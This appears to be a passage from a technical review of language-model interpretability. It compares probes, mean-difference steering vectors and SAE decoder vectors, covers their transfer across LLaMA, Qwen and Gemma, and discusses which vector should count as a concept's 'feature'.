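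Dual steering was tested at the output of Gemma-3-4B on changes such as verb endings and English⇒French, with contexts from ordinary web pages. It was also tested on MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images, with changes such as carrot⇒broccoli. At the same probability of the target concept, dual steering generally preserved the unrelated part of the prediction better than adding the same vector. In one Gemma example, adding the vector to turn "maintain" into "maintains" temporarily gave much of the probability to "to". In one MetaCLIP-2 example, adding the vector to steer from cat to dog made an image with both animals the top match partway through.

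Dual steering was likely to have some advantage, because it directly minimises a divergence closely related to one of the three measures of success. The other two measures, the total probability of the paired words and the ranking of unrelated outputs, are somewhat more independent checks.

The directions tested were mean differences, computed from either the activations h or the dual coordinates φ. Adding the mean difference of the activations often kept the unrelated divergence low, which makes sense because that vector is already a displacement and adding it involves no type mismatch. But dual steering also worked well when it used this displacement as if it were a probe, so its success can't be due only to matching each vector with the right space.

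The probes didn't strictly meet the theorem's assumption. Activations produced by dual steering usually gave the target concept a lower probability than natural activations with the same probe score did. The theorem and experiments cover only the layer that feeds the softmax. Park, Nief and colleagues leave the geometry of earlier layers to future work.

### Transfer between models as a test of the two laws

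Transferring a vector between models is a large change of coordinates, so it can show whether the difference between the two transformation laws matters in practice. Sadeghi and Becker tried this with their truthfulness and sentiment directions in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma.

They fitted two linear maps for each pair of models, using 12,800 neutral texts and no concept labels. Let T be the matrix that predicts the target model's activations from the source model's, and R the matrix for the reverse prediction. Both maps also add a constant. It cancels from a displacement, so a mean difference v becomes Tv. For a probe, substituting the reverse prediction into the score gives

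w·h_source ≈ w·(R h_target) + constant = (Rᵀw)·h_target + constant,

so the probe becomes Rᵀw. If R were the exact inverse of T, these would be the laws Av and A⁻ᵀw. The models have different numbers of dimensions or only roughly matching activations, so Sadeghi and Becker estimated the two maps separately.

Across the 12 combinations of six ordered model pairs and two concepts, transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean difference, when compared at equal side effects. The percentage kept was lower for steering than for probing in 11 of the 12 cases.

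As a control, they also transferred each kind of vector by the other kind's law.

| Vector and models | Correct law | Wrong law |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, into LLaMA or Qwen | 81–91% | 62–87% |
| Probe, into Gemma | 86–91% | −10% to 17% |
| Mean difference, from LLaMA or Qwen | 44–93% | 21–85% |
| Mean difference, from Gemma | 62–81% | −13% to 7% |

The correct law steered better in all 12 cases. The choice mattered most in the cases involving Gemma, probably because a large part of Gemma's mean difference neither helps detect the concept nor affects behaviour.

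Sadeghi and Becker also used each transferred mean difference to detect the concept. Under the probe law, its AUROC in the target closely followed its AUROC in the source (r = 0.98). Under the steering law, it followed the AUROC of the target's own mean difference (r = 0.95). The probe law therefore preserved what a vector detects, while the steering law preserved the direction in which it shifts activations. Both correlations depend heavily on the contrast between Gemma and the other two models.

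Another control used a map that can only rotate the activations, apart from handling the difference in dimensions, so the two laws give the same vector. This map transferred probes about as well as the probe law in 10 of the 12 cases, but did noticeably worse when transferring sentiment probes into Gemma. The distinction between the laws therefore matters mainly when the map stretches the space unevenly. Sadeghi and Becker didn't steer with the rotated vectors.

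The comparison between 81–91% and 44–93% is less clear than it looks, because an AUROC near 1 falls only slightly even when a probe loses much of its separation. A probe with an AUROC of 0.97 that loses a third of its separation still has an AUROC of about 0.90, which is 84% of its original advantage over chance. Measured by separation, transferred probes kept 65–79%, and they outperformed the mean differences in 9 cases, compared with 11 by AUROC. For a third concept, whether the model can answer a question, probes did better in all six pairs by both measures.

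The maps may also be part of the cause. They explained 48–70% of the variance in activations for held-out neutral texts but only 13–47% for the texts about the concepts. A steering direction may therefore have lost strength because of the map rather than because the models represent the concept differently. The 12 cases are also not independent, since they involve only three models, and nine of them were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

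Two of the cases also show that an ordinary cosine can be misleading. The sentiment mean differences from LLaMA and Qwen, once transferred into Gemma, had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference. Yet both steered Gemma in the intended direction, with 72% and 70% of the effect.

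## Which of the vectors is the feature

A probe, a mean difference and a decoder vector can each work well for its own purpose and still point in different directions. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call one form of this mismatch the predict/control discrepancy, where the vector that best predicts a behaviour isn't the one that best changes it. They don't find this shocking in itself, because a probe can rely on correlations that play no causal role in the model. But the discrepancy leaves open which vector, if any, we should call the feature.

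There are five main answers. The feature could be the vector the model adds when the concept is present, the vector later layers read along, both vectors as a pair, any vector that changes the behaviour, or no single vector.

### The vector the model adds

Whatever represents a concept in an activation should be there because the text has that concept. When a text gains the concept and nothing else changes, its activation moves along the pattern, so the pattern is the feature. A mean difference or an SAE's decoder vector estimates this pattern. Liu and Deng note that earlier work usually identifies an SAE feature with its decoder vector alone.

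An advantage of this answer is that the feature doesn't depend on what else the texts are about. Adding texts that vary more in happiness may change the direction of the best probe for truth, but it doesn't change the pattern. Adding texts doesn't change the model either, so there is no reason for the model's feature to change.

But activations also vary with properties the model doesn't use. A forum post from Apollo Research, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, calls these features of the activations, as opposed to features of the model. In one example, a model receives a pair of numbers that always lies on a complicated curve, but it treats the two numbers as independent. Someone studying the activations would find the curve, even though it is a property of the data and not of the model's computation.

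A network could be said to have a feature for a concept if it stores information about the concept, even if it never uses that information. By this definition, an untrained network would have the feature without having learned anything, because its activations also shift when the concept changes.

*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) tracks dictionary features through training. Largely the same inputs activated a feature at step 1,000 and at step 143,000, but its decoder vectors at those two steps were almost unrelated. If it was the same feature at both steps, its decoder vector can't be what defines it.

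This objection is weaker than it looks. The claim that the pattern is the feature applies to a model with one particular set of weights, and the same model can use a different vector for the same concept when its weights change. Training may also have rotated the whole activation space, which would change every vector's direction without changing what any of them did.

### The vector later layers read

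A concept affects what the model writes only if later layers respond to it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a view on which a direction gets its interpretation from how the model learned to use it in prediction. Later layers get information from an activation by taking dot products with their own weights. If both points are right, the feature is the direction of the weights that later layers use to detect the concept.

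That direction differs from the researcher's probe, whose weights come from labelled texts and may use information that the later layers ignore. Apollo's post describes a small network in which the right direction can be found only from the later weights. The network takes a number x and approximates x² by adding up ten hidden units in fixed proportions. Those proportions define one direction in the ten-dimensional space of hidden activations, and changes along the nine directions at right angles to it don't affect the output.

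An SAE trained on the hidden activations would probably not find that direction. A commenter on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* pointed out that gradients would reveal it, because the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden activations always points along it.

The x² network has a single reader, but a large language model has many. Thousands of neurons and attention heads take dot products with the same activation, and several of them may respond to a concept along different directions. One could pick the direction that most influences some behaviour as the feature, but a different behaviour might give a different direction.

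We also can't learn from the weights alone what a direction represents. Another commenter noted that we can know everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B and still know nothing about its safety until we learn what A and B are. To find out, we have to see which texts give a high reading. A defender can accept this and still hold that the later weights determine the feature's direction, since we use the texts to name the feature.

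### A sum of contributions or a list of readings

Commenters also disagreed about whether the best vector for probing is the best one for steering. One said it wasn't. Another replied that if v represents a feature, v must also be its best probe, because the dot product of v with itself is as large as possible. The second commenter later conceded that the best probe should also be orthogonal to the other features' vectors, and suggested that it might be better to treat an activation as something we can measure along many directions, and that treating it as a sum of feature vectors may be a mistake.

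In reply, the first commenter wrote the activation as a sum, Σ fᵢvᵢ, and said that the most selective steering vector for feature i is the one orthogonal to every other vⱼ.

The commenters disagree because a sum and a list of readings require different steering vectors. The table shows this for the two vectors from the dictionary example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

| What the two vectors are | Vector that changes only the first feature | Vector that reads only the first feature |
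|---|---|---|
| Contributions to a sum | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) |
| Directions for taking readings | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) |

The first commenter's rule gives (1, −0.75), which is right for a list of readings. But the same comment describes the activation as a sum, as in the dictionary example. In that case, (1, −0.75) is the vector to read with, not the one to add.

Both descriptions are true of a transformer, because earlier layers add to the residual stream and later layers read from it. Models differ in how well the directions that later layers read along match the contributions. Suppose the contributions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and later layers read the first feature along (1, −0.75) and the second along (0, 1.25). These readings recover both contributions exactly, and the vector that changes only the first reading is again (1, 0). So if later layers cancel the interference between features,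 the two descriptions give the same steering vector. If they don't, adding the exact contribution of one feature will disturb the readings of others.

When there are more readings than dimensions, usually no vector changes exactly one reading. jake_mendel, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, tentatively suggests why this may not matter much. On this account, later layers take many readings and may treat small ones as zero to deal with interference. A small random push changes every reading slightly, so it has little effect, while a push along a feature's vector concentrates its change in a few readings. A steering vector could then be selective in practice even though it slightly changes many readings.

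### Both vectors together

Garg and colleagues give each feature two vectors. The model adds the representation vector aᵢ in proportion to the feature's strength, and the probe vector bᵢ recovers that strength. Recovery works if bᵢ·aᵢ is close to 1 and bᵢ·aⱼ is close to 0 for every other feature j. These conditions don't require aᵢ and bᵢ to be equal. On this view, the feature is the pair, so it is a mistake to ask whether the encoder or the decoder holds the "true" vector.

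Garg and colleagues show how far apart the two vectors can be. They start with unit vectors that are almost orthogonal: one vector cᵢ for each feature and two extra ones, a* and b*. They then set

aᵢ = cᵢ + λa* and bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*.

With λ = 3, a feature's representation and probe vectors have a cosine of about 0.1, while the representation vectors of any two features have a cosine of about 0.9. The probes still read each feature accurately, because a* and b* contribute almost nothing to the dot products. But a researcher who compared only the representation vectors would take the features for near-duplicates.

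This arrangement requires long vectors. If neither aᵢ nor bᵢ is longer than γ, and readings have an error below ε, their cosine is at least (1 − ε)/γ². The vectors in the example are about 3.2 long, so their cosine can be as low as 0.1. If both had length 1, they would have to be nearly identical.

The model's own weights also have separate directions for reading and writing. In many transformers, each neuron in an MLP layer multiplies two readings of the activation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats such a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. For each sign, a neuron with a large output responds to approximately one direction and writes along another. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) combines the input weights of a group of neurons to get a reading direction, and their output weights to get a writing direction.

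An SAE entry's two vectors concern the same content, but a neuron can read one thing and write another. For example, a neuron might respond to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Paris". To find the pair of vectors for "Paris", we would have to match the vector this neuron writes with the vectors that later layers read.

Together, the two vectors specify both how to detect the concept and how to change it, which neither does alone, so calling both the feature doesn't just avoid the question. A more serious problem is that many probe vectors can satisfy the conditions. If the representation vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), then (1, −0.75, t) measures the first feature exactly for any t. Using the later layers' weights as the probe vector removes this freedom, but then a concept that no later layer uses has no pair.

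### Whatever changes behaviour

One view is that the feature is whichever vector changes the model's behaviour. Researchers look for features to explain and control what a model does, and a vector that has no effect on behaviour can't help with either. Finding out whether a vector has an effect requires an intervention. One commenter on Apollo's post came close to this view, writing that steering with a feature or projecting it out is more or less enough to show whether the model uses it.

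One of the replies asked how such a test could distinguish a true feature from a vector that has a high cosine with it. Many nearly orthogonal vectors can also have the same effect, which makes the problem worse. A defender could choose the vector with the smallest side effects, F⁻¹g, but g depends on the behaviour, so truthfulness would have one vector for answering "true" or "false" and another for writing an honest reply.

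The effect of a vector can also vary from text to text. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains this while keeping the assumption that each concept has a fixed direction, and drops only the requirement that unrelated concepts have orthogonal directions.

Gao and colleagues define an ideal step from a text's activation to one that expresses the target concept fluently. They treat this step as a sum of contributions from many concepts, whose components at right angles to the step cancel out. A steering vector computed from other texts will deviate from the ideal step. The deviation helps if it mostly contains the target concept and can hinder if it mostly contains others, so two vectors at the same angle to the ideal step can have different results. Gao and colleagues argue that researchers can estimate the size of the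 deviation in advance but can't tell whether it will help.

If they are right, a vector can fail on one text and still be the right one for the concept, which makes it harder to identify a feature by its effects. Their results don't count against fixed concept directions, because the theory assumes that such directions exist.

### No single vector

Some concepts have no single displacement that moves every starting point to the concept. Suppose a model arranged the seasons in a circle, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The score along (0, 1) is highest for summer, so one vector is enough to detect it. But moving to summer requires adding (−1, 1) from spring, (1, 1) from autumn and (0, 2) from winter. The mean difference between summer and the other seasons is (0, 1.33), and adding it to any of the other three doesn't give summer.

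A curved representation is therefore a bigger problem for the claim that the feature is a displacement than for the claim that it is a reader. Fel and colleagues similarly suggest that we may be able to read a curved concept linearly even when changing it requires a nonlinear intervention.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested such interventions in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. For days of the week, distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 when they used straight-line distances between activations. For people's ages, the correlations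 were 0.999 and 0.36.

When Wurgaft and colleagues moved an activation along the curve from one day to another, the probability shifted through the days in between. Moving it in a straight line made the probability jump between days that weren't neighbours. In some tasks, near the midpoint, unrelated words became more likely than any possible answer. They conclude that the problem in steering is to find the right geometry rather than the right direction.

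This argument is persuasive for a concept with many ordered values. But both paths began and ended at the same activations and differed only in their intermediate steps, so one vector was enough to get from Tuesday to Friday. A concept with two values, such as true and false, may have no meaningful intermediate steps.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses have linear directions, from a weak one, in which some do. Features represented as circles or spirals refute only the strong version. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) also argues that isolated directions miss complex structures in activations, but other concepts could still have directions.

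Someone who thinks features are directions can also divide a curve into short pieces and give each piece its own vector. Apollo's post describes an SAE that divides a curve into 500 pieces while the model divides it into 100, with finer pieces where the later computation needs more precision. The activations fit both divisions, so we can determine the number of features only from how the later layers use the activations.

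Even for concepts with a fixed direction, there is another reason to deny that any single vector is the feature. If we call a vector the feature because it is useful for a task, then deception will have one feature for detection and another for suppression.

This can seem to give up on describing the model itself. Commenters on Apollo's post argued about such a case. Suppose later layers use colour and shape separately, but an SAE learns "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle", because one active entry is sparser than two. One commenter said it was moot which set the model uses. "Red square" and "red circle" cover everything red, so together they should give the same account of what red does as a single "red" entry would.

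One of the post's authors had already objected that the individual numbers in an activation also describe it completely, yet nobody thinks those numbers must be the features. The commenter answered that the SAE's entries at least correspond to concepts people understand.

Experiments can test part of this dispute. One vector for colour and one for shape are enough to predict the model's behaviour if changing blue to red has the same effect on squares as on circles, but not if the later layers respond specially to red squares. The result doesn't depend on what the researcher wants to use the features for.

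### Four hard cases

The five answers give different verdicts when reading, writing and steering come apart. The table describes four such cases with two coordinates each.

| Case | How texts move the activation | What later layers respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts that never occur apart | (1, 1) | h₁ for one behaviour, h₂ for another |
| A direction that reads perfectly and does nothing | (0, 1) | h₁ |
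| A direction that steers although texts never move along it | (1, 0) | h₁ + 5h₂ |
| A concept the model stores twice | (1, 0) for the current token, (0, 1) for the previous one | 3h₁ + h₂ |

When two concepts always occur together, the activations only ever contain the sum of their vectors, so no probe, mean difference or SAE trained on them can separate the concepts. Defining the feature as the displacement gives one feature, while defining it as the reader gives two, because later layers use the coordinates separately. Defining it as a pair of displacement and reader gives one displacement with two readers. Steering can also control the two behaviours separately, but the texts give no way to tell which coordinate belongs to which concept. Treating the concepts as a subspace doesn't help, since the activations move along a single line.

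Fel and colleagues avoided this problem by making new inputs. In one version of their Waterbirds test, the background always matched the type of bird. They placed 64 birds on both backgrounds and used the average difference between the two versions as the background direction. Penalising reliance on this direction raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 51.6% to at least 93%. This method can't separate concepts that necessarily occur together, such as having three sides and having three angles, and whether to count those as two concepts depends on our vocabulary.

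A probe may detect a concept perfectly along a direction that has no effect on later layers or behaviour. That direction is a feature if a feature is a displacement in the activations, but not if a feature is what later layers read or what changes behaviour. It also doesn't qualify if a feature is a pair of write and read directions and the reader must be part of the model, because the model writes it but never reads it. If features are defined by their use, it can be a feature for monitoring but not for steering. A monitor based on it would work as long as the direction continued to accompany the concept.

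In this example, the concept moves activations along (1, 0), and later layers read along (1, 5). It is more sensible to describe the feature by both directions than by whichever vector steers best. Adding (0, 1) changes the behaviour five times as much as adding (1, 0), but no text moves activations along (0, 1), so adding it imitates the concept's effect without being how the model represents the concept. The read direction (1, 5) would be misleading on its own, because most of its length is along a coordinate that ordinary texts never change. For someone interested only in control, (0, 1) may still be the most useful vector.

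**A concept the model stores twice.** Wattenberg and Viégas describe how this could happen. Suppose an attention layer adds to each token's activation a transformed copy of the previous token's:

t′ᵢ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁.

If v marks toxic content, Av marks that the previous token was toxic. An SAE would probably learn the two as separate entries, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. A probe trained on many tokens might find v + Av, while one trained only on the last token of each prompt, which may be a harmless function word, might find Av alone.

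In the table, v is (1, 0) and Av is (0, 1). The toxicity of the next word depends three times as much on the current token as on the previous one. Subtracting a vector of length 1 lowers toxicity by 1 along Av, by 2.8 along v + Av, and by 3.2 along (3, 1), the best direction. So the predict/control discrepancy can appear even when both probes detect something real. Wattenberg and Viégas present this as a plausible mechanism and don't claim to have found it in a model.

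The displacement view treats "this token is toxic" and "the previous token was toxic" as two features. They look like one concept stored twice only because the label "toxic" doesn't specify position. Each can also have its own pair if later layers read both. The later layers in the example read only the combination (3, 1), which is also the best steering direction, so the reading and steering views give a single vector that mixes the two. The plane containing v and Av includes all of these vectors but doesn't determine how to weight them.

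### Claims about the model and choices of definition

Whether to call the displacement, the reader, the pair or the steering vector the feature is a choice of definition. Two researchers who knew how every text moves the activations, what every later weight reads and what every added vector does would predict the same result for every experiment, even if they disagreed about which to call the feature. But each definition picks out a definite vector, or pair of vectors, only if the model meets certain conditions.

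| What we call the feature | What has to be true of the model |
|---|---|
| The vector the model adds | The concept shifts activations by about the same vector in every text |
| The vector later layers read | Later layers respond to the concept along about the same direction |
| The pair | Both of the above |
| Whatever changes behaviour | One direction steers much better than the others, and does so across texts |
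| A subspace or curved surface | The shift depends on the starting point or has several independent parts |
| Whatever suits the task | Nothing in particular |

Experiments can determine whether a given concept lies on a curve or has one fixed displacement. No experiment can refute the claim that the feature depends on the task, because that claim makes no prediction about the model.

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, location in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. Two researchers who disagree about "the truth direction" may be using different definitions, or they may share a definition but have different evidence, and another experiment would help only in the second case.
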